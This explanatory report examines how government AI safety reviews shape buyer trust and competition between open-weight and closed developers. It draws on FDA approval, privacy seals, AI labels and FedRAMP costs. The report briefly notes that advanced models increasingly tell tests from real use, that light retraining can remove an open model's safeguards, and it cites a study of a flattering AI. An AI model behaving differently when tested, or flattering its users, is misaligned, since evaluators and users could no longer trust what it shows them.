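# How government safety reviews affect trust in, and competition between, open and closed AI developers

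## How a government safety review can change a market

A government safety review is any official testing, registration or approval of an AI model, whether mandatory or voluntary. Governments run these reviews mainly because they worry that capable models could help people attack computer systems or make biological weapons. The reviews also have commercial effects. Business customers use the results to judge a model's risk. Developers have to commit staff time, arrange outside testing and accept delays. An authority that objects to what it finds may also order a product off the market, cutting off customers who had built on it. How much each of these effects matters depends a good deal on whether the developer publishes its model or keeps it on its own servers.

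### Open-weight and closed models

Training a language model produces a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Customers can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner, and the operator can change or end that service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access and counts the lower four as closed. Its examples of closed models include Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight.

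People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers withhold their training data and training code. The licence may also be restrictive. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), point to Llama, whose licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate terms from Meta.

For a review, the difference between open and closed models matters most when someone finds a problem after release. The operator of a closed model can fix it for every customer by updating its own servers, or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but the old copies keep working and nobody can recall them. Download platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that is a real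 barrier to casual misusers, but not to a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. It describes release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. So a reviewer who wants to be able to stop an open-weight model has to decide before publication, when the reviewer knows least about how people will use it. With a closed model, the reviewer can allow the release and keep watching how people use it.

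Reviews of open and closed models also examine different things. A tester can examine a closed model together with its operator's filters and monitoring. Users of an open-weight model can run it without those safeguards and can retrain it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-funded group could make from the weights, and to test again after any material change in training data, methods or tools. They also want a lower threshold for what counts as dangerous. Under that standard, the same model with identical parameters could pass as a hosted service and fail as a download.

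A customer who downloads an open model can check that it is exactly the one the testers examined, because the file does not change, whereas a closed service may have changed several times since its review. Tse and colleagues also point out that advanced models, whether open or closed, increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test proves less than it used to.

### Testing, registration, certification and approval

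A "review" can mean any of several procedures, which require very different things of a developer. The *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, gives the international definitions of testing and certification. Testing means determining a product's characteristics by a specified procedure, and someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product has been shown to meet specified requirements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models.

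Registration is a lighter requirement, at least in principle, because a system can be registered without anyone testing it. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2023) defines registration as a duty to give a regulator information about a system, possibly with a ban on using unregistered systems.

Under an approval regime, a developer may not sell or release a product until an authority agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a regime for advanced AI, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs and the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. Guha and colleagues call this kind of government permission "licensing". According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a government could require a license before wide deployment, or even before development, because someone could steal or leak a model before it is deployed.

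A review can also be officially voluntary while developers believe they cannot safely skip it, perhaps because the government has other ways to hurt them. This is de facto licensing, and it may affect the market much as an approval regime would.

It also matters who does the checking. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* distinguishes between checks by the supplier, the buyer, an independent third party and the government, which has a special role where regulation requires the check. According to the guide, higher risk generally calls for more independence. But a procedure that is too demanding adds cost and delay, while one that is too light leaves buyers without enough confidence to accept the product.

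### The review signal

A review signal is what a buyer infers about a model's risk from whether it passed, failed, skipped or was exempt from a review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models (10%) have a serious flaw, and a review catches 60% of the flawed models and never fails a sound one. Then 60 models fail and 940 pass, of which 40 (4.3%) are flawed. A pass therefore lowers the buyer's estimate of the risk from 10% to 4.3%, which is still a fair amount.

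If a share *p* of models is flawed, and a review catches a share *d* of those and passes every sound model, the chance that a model which passed is flawed is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Suppose 10% of models are flawed. If the review catches 90% of them, a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being flawed. If it catches only 20%, the chance is 8.2%, and a pass is hardly worth advertising. Real reviewers also fail sound models. If a review of 1,000 models caught 60% of the flawed ones and failed 5% of the sound ones, a model that passed would have about a 4.5% chance of being flawed, but 45 of the 105 models that failed would be sound, and their developers would lose sales needlessly.

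If a model is exempt from the review, as open models are under the US framework of August 2026, the buyer learns nothing new about it. The buyer's estimate therefore stays at 10%, assuming that exempt models are on average no better or worse than the rest. The model looked exactly as risky as its rivals before the review existed, but it now looks more than twice as risky as the ones that passed. This makes its developer less competitive even though the model hasn't changed.

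If a developer could have entered the review but chose not to, that choice may be evidence about its model. Suppose 100 developers have flawed models, and half of them know about the flaw and stay out. Another 100 developers with sound models stay out because of the expense. Then 50 of the 150 models that never entered have a flaw. The models that enter and pass look better than they would if every developer had entered, because some of the flawed models stayed out.

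| Status of the model | Chance of a serious flaw if every eligible developer enters | Chance if some decline as described |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Declined | no such models | 33% |
| Exempt | 10% | 10% |

If buyers believe that developers declined review for reasons unrelated to flaws, such as cost alone or distrust of the government, the 33% falls back to 10%. Buyers may also fail to distinguish models that were exempt from review from those whose developers declined it, in which case they will suspect exempt models without good reason.

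In theory, if buyers judge all unreviewed products by their average quality, the seller with the best product has a reason to ask for a review. The average of the rest then falls, which gives the next-best seller the same reason, and so on until only the worst products remain unreviewed. Economists call this unraveling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on why unraveling often fails to happen and on whether certifiers report accurately.

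*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, largely as theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. So declining a review may or may not make a model look worse than 10%. A company that picks an AI supplier once every few years gets little such feedback, though a large bank with its own testing staff is probably harder to fool.

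All of this assumes that reviewers look for the flaws customers care about, and often they won't. Testing whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon reveals little about whether it will leak customer records or misread a contract. Likewise, reviewers of open-weight models worry about variants with safeguards removed, which mostly don't matter to a business that runs the original. A buyer who treats a pass as a general mark of quality infers more than the tests can support.

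### Fixed compliance costs

The cost of complying with a rule is fixed if it does not grow with a developer's sales. If a review costs $2 million in documents, lawyers and testing, that is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion and 20% for a developer with sales of $10 million. The smaller developer has to raise its prices, cut other spending or stay out of the market, and if every major release needs a new review, it has to pay again each time.

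Guha and colleagues expect that licensing could burden developers with fewer resources and leave market power with a handful of rich companies. Companies that advocate licensing may also benefit from it, they write; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the US Senate to create a licensing agency in 2023. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, warns that even monitoring, a milder policy, could be costly for companies, especially smaller ones. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) lists compliance costs among the factors that can reinforce market concentration. These are predictions rather than counts of firms that left the market.

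The best reason to doubt that safety reviews put small developers at a disadvantage is that the most capable models are already expensive. According to *Certified Safe*, by 2024 they cost more than $100 million to train. A $2 million review would add less than 2% to that cost, and a rule that covers only such models would not affect a developer with $10 million in sales. This argument holds only while the threshold stays high. Guha and colleagues doubt that a high threshold would work well, because developers can split their work to stay under it and because smaller models can be dangerous too. A regulator who takes those concerns seriously will lower the threshold, and the rule will then cover small developers.

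A developer's size and its openness affect the burden of a review separately. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, which all have plenty of lawyers, have published open-weight models, and many small companies sell closed ones. The 20% in the example comes from size alone. Openness adds other burdens, such as testing tampered versions of the model. A developer that gives its weights away may also have little revenue to cover the cost of a review, since other companies can host the model and collect the fees.

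Some duties are impossible for an open-weight developer to meet, however much it spends. Nobel and colleagues give the example of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required certifications about monitoring and about safeguards after release, which a developer no longer controls once it has published its weights.

### Withdrawal risk

Withdrawal risk is the risk that a government order or a vendor's decision cuts off a model that a business depends on, as happened to customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The damage depends on how hard it is to switch to another model. The business may have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and retrain its staff, and the work stops until it has done so. A firm that expects a 2% chance each year of a cut-off costing $5 million should be willing to pay up to $100,000 a year for a working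 fallback, or more if it could not survive the loss.

One possible fallback is an open-weight model that the customer runs on its own machines, with no continuing relationship with the developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which a government can run on an isolated classified network without a contract with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. Nobody can recall the weights, which worries safety reviewers but reassures the customer that it can keep using the model.

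According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a closed service brings updates and the provider's own controls, while open weights let a business keep its data in house and decide when to change versions, but require it to handle deployment and maintenance. Open weights also do not eliminate the risk of losing access to a model. Many businesses rent an open-weight model from a cloud company, which can stop offering it, and a government can forbid the use of a model even where it cannot delete the copies. A second closed supplier may also serve as a backup, provided the same government order does not affect both suppliers.

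### Measuring concentration

These effects do not all favor the same developers. Under a review that exempts open-weight models, their developers save the $2 million but do not get the pass, and their customers hold copies that no vendor can switch off. Which effect is strongest cannot be settled by reasoning alone, so it makes sense to look at how the market ends up divided.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A single firm with the whole market gives the maximum, 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and those above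 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Suppose that the smallest of the four firms finds the review too expensive and leaves, and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size. Their shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2, and the HHI rises to about 3,580. If all the departing firm's customers went to the leader, the HHI would be 3,800, and if they all went to the smallest survivor, it would be 3,400. For comparison, when two firms merge in a highly concentrated market, US authorities presume that a rise of more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power, though that presumption has no legal force when a firm leaves without merging.

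The result depends heavily on how the market is defined, and open-weight models make that harder. A free download brings in no revenue, so an index based on sales leaves it out. Suppose the four firms handle 100 units of use between them, and five other developers each have an open-weight model that handles 10 units. The HHI is still 3,000 when measured by sales, but it falls to about 1,560 when measured by use, which is only moderately concentrated.

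A higher HHI does not by itself show harm, which has to be judged from prices, quality and the arrival of new firms. Customers may have moved to a better or cheaper product, or the firm that left may have been selling flawed models. Even in merger cases, the U.S. Department of Justice treats high and rising concentration as a sign that competition *may* suffer. Lumen Learning's *Corporate Mergers*, an economics text, quotes the U.S. Federal Trade Commission's view that most mergers help competition and consumers by making firms more efficient, though some lead to higher prices and less innovation. Whether concentration harms the AI market is an open question. Nobel and colleagues report the argument that a few large firms are easier to supervise and better able to compete with state-backed rivals, and the reply that firms without competitors are under less pressure to invest in safety.

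A rise in market concentration after a new rule doesn't show that the rule caused it. AI markets also shift because training gets more expensive or one company releases a much better model. A before-and-after comparison helps if the rule took effect on a specific date and the market responded quickly, but a comparison group helps more. If the HHI, a measure of market concentration, rises from 3,000 to 3,400 in a country with the rule and from 3,000 to 3,300 over the same months in a similar country without it, the best estimate of the rule's effect is 100 points, not 400. This works only if the two markets would otherwise have moved together, which is a strong assumption in AI because the same developers sell the same models almost everywhere. If a developer changes its product worldwide to satisfy one government, the rule also affects the comparison country, and the study will understate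 the rule's effect.

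## Medical approval in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs an approval system for drugs and high-risk medical devices. Parts of it are more than sixty years old, so economists have had time to measure its effects on companies and their customers. People who want governments to license AI models often cite it as the example to follow.

### How the FDA reviews drugs and devices

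A company tests a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety and dosage in a small group of people. Phase 2 trials look for early signs that the drug works against a particular disease. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The FDA then decides whether to approve the drug for the uses that the trials support. Until 1962, companies had to show only that a drug was safe, but that year Congress began requiring them to prove that it works too.

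The approval requirements for a medical device depend on its risk. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) describes the three classes that Congress created in 1976. Class I includes elastic bandages, Class II includes infusion pumps, and Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, which usually requires randomized trials with thousands of patients that cost tens of millions of dollars. Most Class II devices take a shorter route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study are typically enough, and a straightforward case can take only months.

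The law puts a new kind of device in Class III by default because it has no existing equivalent. The manufacturer can ask the FDA to move it to a lower class if it is lower-risk. Two companies with equally safe products may therefore face very different costs, depending on which came first.

### Who pays for approval

The first device of its kind takes longer to approve, even when every competitor also needs premarket approval. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk device of each kind spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in regulatory approval than those that followed. That implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. An earlier version of the study used data on 847 premarket approvals between 1977 and 2007, in 249 of the FDA's product categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

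Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. So uncertainty about what evidence the FDA wants seems to delay the pioneer, and its competitors benefit once the FDA has made its requirements clear.

Stern roughly estimates that the delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news report on the research, puts the added cost at $6.7 million, against an average cost of $94 million. It also reports that private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the first ones. This fits Stern's explanation that delay is harder on companies that are short of money. But small companies may also lack the research budget to invent a new kind of device, or may sell themselves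 to larger ones before approval. Approval data also omit companies that gave up along the way.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, came closer to isolating the effect of the rules. The FDA had loosened its requirements for some established types of device and not for others, so Rogers could compare them. Loosening the rules increased the number and quality of new technologies, most of all among smaller companies and those with less experience of regulation. More companies entered, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper. The FDA already knew these types of device well, though, so the result is only weak evidence of what would happen if it loosened its requirements for something new.

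The largest drug companies may even have gained from regulation. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used trends in research productivity in the United Kingdom as a control, so that a slowdown common to both countries would not count as an effect of the FDA. Smaller US companies, by research spending, suffered "devastating" losses of research productivity. The largest had moderate losses and apparently gained overall, because reduced competition brought them extra sales worth more than the lost research. This goes further than the fixed-cost argument, which predicts only that large firms suffer less.

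Britain tightened its own drug rules in the 1960s, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, so Thomas's comparison may understate the FDA's effect. The comparison could also overstate the effect if small American firms were falling behind for other reasons, such as the rising cost of research.

### What buyers learn from trials

Buyers also learn from trials which products work. Grennan and Town weighed this benefit against the drawbacks for coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. During the period they studied, 2004 to 2013, private certifiers in the European Union checked a stent's safety and basic performance. The FDA also required proof of effectiveness, which often meant a much larger trial. Grennan and Town used monthly stent prices and quantities from 372 hospitals in the United States and 416 in five European countries.

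| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers in the market, on average | 4 | 21 |
| Stents on sale, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total time in trials | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of ten months later than in Europe, and 23% of the stents that European doctors used never reached the US market. Four manufacturers of equal size would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 2,500, which indicates a highly concentrated market, while 21 would give 476. Testing does not explain the whole gap between the US and Europe, because a company also needs a sales force to enter the US market. Europe had more products even among balloon catheters, which are lower-risk and face similar rules in both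 regions, though the difference was smaller.

Grennan and Town studied European hospitals to find out what doctors learned from US stent trials. Some stents on sale in Europe were in US trials at the time, so doctors were getting far more information about them than about the others. At the start, usage varied about equally within the two groups. Over two years, the variation among stents in US trials fell by more than half, and their average use, relative to the number of patients who got no stent, rose by about 170%. Among the other stents, variation fell by about 15% and average use rose by about 55%.

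By the usual statistical standard, chance could account for either of these differences between the groups, but other evidence makes learning the more likely explanation. Balloon catheters showed no such pattern. And a promising stent called CoStar saw its share of the European market fall sharply after its full trial showed that it was less effective than existing stents, which would be odd if trials were only a form of advertising. The manufacturer apparently hadn't known this before the trial either, so testing can be valuable even when no seller is hiding a flaw.

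Grennan and Town found no jump in European demand for a stent when its US trial ended or when the FDA approved it. Cardiologists had been following the results at conferences and in journals as they came out. These expert buyers responded more to the published evidence than to the approval. If a government reviews an AI model but keeps the results confidential, buyers learn only the verdict.

Grennan and Town then used the European data to estimate a model of how doctors choose stents. The model implies that 12.5% of the patients examined would receive a stent without any testing, and 24.0% would with the tests that Europe required. A further year of trials would raise the share to 27.9%, and a second year would raise it only to 29.7%. Each month of trials costs about $1.6 million, by an industry estimate, and delays patients' access to the product.

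Total surplus, the combined gain to patients and manufacturers after costs, would have been highest with trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe's, which would have raised it by 3.9% to 6.3%. US policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Europe also shared in the benefit without doing the extra testing, and European surplus would have fallen by 6.4% if the United States had stopped doing it. Sam Peltzman's influential 1973 study of the 1962 drug law had concluded that requiring proof of effectiveness left people worse off, but it covered a different product and period.

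The result for stents depends on their particular circumstances. In the version of the model where expensive trials keep some products off the market, the best amount of extra testing falls to zero if trials cost five times as much, if new stents differ half as much in quality, or if a month of trials yields a fifth as much information. The last condition could easily apply to AI, where the tests are still new.

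Both regions tested stents for safety, so the study can't show what would happen without safety tests. It also doesn't count the loss of devices that nobody developed because approval looked too expensive. The work of Thomas and Rogers suggests that such losses can be large.

### An FDA for AI

The case for copying the FDA is partly about demand. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a regulator that can make a company run experiments before selling a product and can veto the product. Suppose a product has succeeded in 4 of 10 tries, so the best estimate of its quality is 40%. The company would sell it, but the regulator requires an estimate above 41%, so the company has to run another experiment. A success raises the estimate to 5 in 11, or 45%, and a failure lowers it to 36%.

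Either way, people know more about the product than if the company could have sold it immediately. In the model, buyers who are less uncertain are more willing to use approved products and quicker to switch to better ones, even if approval hardly improves average quality. Grennan and Town's estimate that stent use would fall by about half without testing fits this prediction. However, the model has only one company and leaves out many costs of approval. Carpenter and colleagues say that the model does not by itself justify an FDA for other products.

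Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell. The paper defines approval regulation by two elements, a required minimum of experiments and a license that depends on them. On this account, a license without serious experiments would give buyers little reason for confidence.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying medical approval would suit the most advanced AI models. The product that the regulator would approve is hard to define. Some harms are so uncertain that nobody can assign them a probability, and they may spread beyond the people who use the model. Several parties also share the work of building, adapting and running it. Carpenter and Ezell think that better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could ease some of these problems. *Certified Safe* lists seven steps to take before an approval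 regime begins, three of them urgent.

A general-purpose AI model is harder to define as a product than a stent is. A stent has one purpose, and a trial can count how many patients die, have a heart attack or need a repeat procedure within a year. A general-purpose model may be used to draft contracts or write software, and no single result shows whether it works. A regulator can choose a few dangers and test for those, but approval then means much less to a buyer than it does for a stent. Trials can still test AI that has a narrow task. A program that looks for tumors in scans, for example, has an error rate that a trial can measure. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024.

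Drugs are a little closer to general-purpose models than this suggests, because doctors often prescribe an approved drug for a disease it wasn't tested on. But a doctor makes that decision, which is rarely true when someone finds a new use for a chatbot. Medical trials are also slow. The median stent that entered the US market had spent 28 months in trials, while AI developers often replace their leading models within a year. If each new version needed a full trial, it could be obsolete before approval.

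Stern's result suggests that publishing the standards for AI safety reviews would be a fairly easy improvement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July 2026 that nobody knew what had made some reviewed models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. If AI resembles medical devices, unclear standards burden the first developer of a new kind of model the most, and small developers will be less willing to go first.

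Another strength of the FDA's approach, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), is that a company has a strong reason to obey the law when it cannot sell a product without approval. Rich technology companies, by contrast, can treat fines as an ordinary business expense. A government veto before release would give both closed and open-weight developers this stronger reason to comply, provided they are within the government's reach.

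After a drug is released, the FDA can require its manufacturer to report injuries, change the label or stop selling it. But an open-weight model has no single seller that a regulator could hold to such conditions, because other companies host and retrain it.

The regulator could require each company that hosts or modifies the model to get its own approval, much as every maker of a generic drug must. Many small companies would then have to pay for a review of a model they got for free. A shorter route like 510(k), for versions close to an approved model, would reduce the expense. But a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards, so similarity to an approved model is poor evidence that a new version is equally safe.

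Monitoring after release is easier for closed models too. Grennan and Town estimate that if doctors learned as much from ordinary use of stents as from trials, the extra trials before sale would be unnecessary and total surplus could be up to 18% higher. In practice, doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use because nobody systematically matched stents with patients' results. The operator of a closed model could supply records of its use and the results, but nobody has a full set for an open-weight model. A regulator that relied on monitoring would therefore probably ask for more testing before an open-weight model is published.

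## Trust seals, AI labels and cloud authorisation

The cardiologists in Grennan and Town's study could read the results of a stent's trial. Most people who buy software or use a website see only a mark of approval and have to guess how thorough the review was. If they overestimate it, a weak review can lead them to make worse choices.

### Privacy seals on websites

In January 2006, about 1,550 websites had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known private certifier of online privacy, which charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether certified sites deserved more trust than others.

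The test used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that checked websites automatically. Its systems entered a different email address in each sign-up form to count the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to check for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular. The comparison included BBBOnLine, a stricter certifier linked to the Better Business Bureau.

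| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Not certified by BBBOnLine | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign for visitors, because sites that carried it did worse on an automated test than sites that didn't. Certified sites tend to be more complex, which gives them more ways to fail such a test, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members still did worse, and they also did worse after adjustments for a site's popularity and type.

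Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the sites with the most to hide were the most eager to get a seal. A careful certifier would have turned them away, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices and earned a fee only if it approved them. It reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 user complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

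A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if good sellers are more likely to hold it than bad ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. In the earlier calculations on review signals, developers who knew about a flaw stayed out of the review, which made a pass more reassuring. But when a review is easy to pass, knowing about a flaw gives developers a reason to enter.

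TRUSTe's members seem to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8% of members were in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These shares are not comparable with the 5.4% above, apparently because the full list includes less popular sites. Edelman applied current ratings to past members, so the trend is reliable only if sites did not change their behaviour. One possible reason for the decline is that users learn slowly. The first members gave the seal a good reputation, and less scrupulous sites could profit from it until users noticed.

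TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman could still be right if both claims are true, because rejecting 12% of an unusually bad group of applicants can leave sites that are worse than average. TRUSTe and the study also measured different things. TRUSTe didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could send hundreds a week and keep its seal. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from users who thought the seal promised more than it did.

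BBBOnLine required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites, but the difference could be due to chance. Its checks were also slow. When Edelman was writing, it had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the program to new applicants. A government that wants to review every AI model will face a similar choice between thorough and quick checks.

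### Labels for AI

Researchers have mostly studied AI labels by asking the public about imaginary products. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and gender, and interviewed 12 others. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in both from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and then rated the same systems again, imagining that each had earned the label.

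The survey used an existing label, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. The survey had no control group, though, and people who have just read about a label can guess what the researchers expect, so the real effect may be smaller.

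Many participants noticed gaps in the label, and only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI. Interviewees pointed out that it didn't cover accuracy, and some thought that a label without accuracy figures could encourage blind trust. (The criteria for "reliability" include keeping the service running, but not accuracy.) Participants also misjudged some of what the label did cover. "Security" meant roughly what 11 of the 12 interviewees had expected, but "fair user interaction" matched the expectations of only two.

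In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments that did have control groups, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. The largest sample was broadly representative of the UK population. Some participants read that a panel of experts had checked a fictional AI system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. Their trust in its competence averaged 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 among participants who read that the system had no label. Unlike in the Swiss survey, the effect was about the same for high-stakes and low-stakes uses.

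The second experiment compared a simple label with one that also listed seven guidelines for trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust in the system's competence by another half point, even though a list of guidelines does not show how well a system meets them. De Almeida and colleagues did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the labels.

In their largest experiment, participants who had seen a labeled system rated the competence of a different, unlabeled one at 3.9, compared with 4.2 among those who had seen no labels. The first group was also less willing to use it. An AI model exempt from a review could suffer in the same way when its rivals pass. Participants read only that the second system had not received a label, so they couldn't tell whether it had failed, declined or never been eligible.

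Before labels exist, people seem to assume that a product is about average. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people to rate imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first with no label and then with labels for low, medium or high data security. They trusted the unlabeled products about as much as those with a medium label. But they rated the unlabeled products before they had heard of the labels, so the result doesn't show how much they would trust an unlabeled product when others had labels.

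*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A government review may therefore do little to reassure customers, including many foreign ones, who distrust that government. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves for AI labels.

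One proposed explanation for the mixed results reviewed in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) is that a label helps only when people don't already trust a system much. That would fit the larger gain for high-stakes uses in the Swiss survey. It would also mean that passing a review helps an unknown developer more than a famous one, which would partly make up for the cost being a heavier burden on the unknown developer.

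A label can also backfire. The AI vendor OwnYourAI, summarizing an academic experiment, reports that trust fell more sharply when a certified system proved unreliable than when an uncertified one did, because certification had raised expectations. This account is second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible.

People don't always act on the trust they report. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter users.

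The experiment compared three warning labels with no label. The two more explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and hardly changed how much the AI's advice influenced people.

Specific information seems to help people more than a general warning. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy score, they delegated no more often but chose much better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems.

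In a version where participants could see everything relevant about quality, they still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost around 20% compared with delegating every decision.

All of this is weak evidence about corporate buyers. The participants were mostly members of the public judging products that didn't exist, with none of their own money at stake. A bank can test a model on its own documents, ask for the audit report and negotiate compensation in case something goes wrong. A small company may be more like a consumer. *Trust in data processing*, by the German research institute WIK, identifies 49 seals and certificates that could be relevant to small and medium-sized companies. These companies often can't tell whether a seal meets their needs without doing their own research.

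### FedRAMP and what it costs

US federal agencies are more like corporate buyers, since they have security staff and large budgets. In 2011 the government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to check the security of cloud services used by agencies. The aim is to review each service once and let many agencies rely on the result.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes two routes to authorization, one through a central board and the other through a single agency. On the agency route, a provider first finds an agency to sponsor it, then writes a security plan and hires an independent assessor to test the service and report any weaknesses. After the provider plans how to address them, the agency reviews the documents, weighs the risk and grants an "authority to operate". FedRAMP's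 office then reviews the assessment and designates the service as authorized.

The provider pays the assessor, much as websites paid TRUSTe. But an agency that wants to use the service also examines the assessor's work, and its own data is at risk if the service is insecure.

GAO asked 13 providers about their costs. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The figures are hard to compare because one provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and infrastructure upgrades. Agencies' own costs were mostly between $69,000 and $400,000 for each service they sponsored.

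Providers also told GAO that sponsors were hard to find, which is probably a bigger obstacle for a newcomer than for a company that already sells to the government. GAO did not measure how many small providers gave up or never applied, so its figures show a fixed cost but not an effect on market concentration.

By April 2023, FedRAMP had authorized 300 cloud services, and another 92 were going through the process. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that by mid-2024 it had authorized fewer than 350 in ten years. At least 75 more were waiting for its review, which would take a year and a half at its recent pace of under 50 a year.

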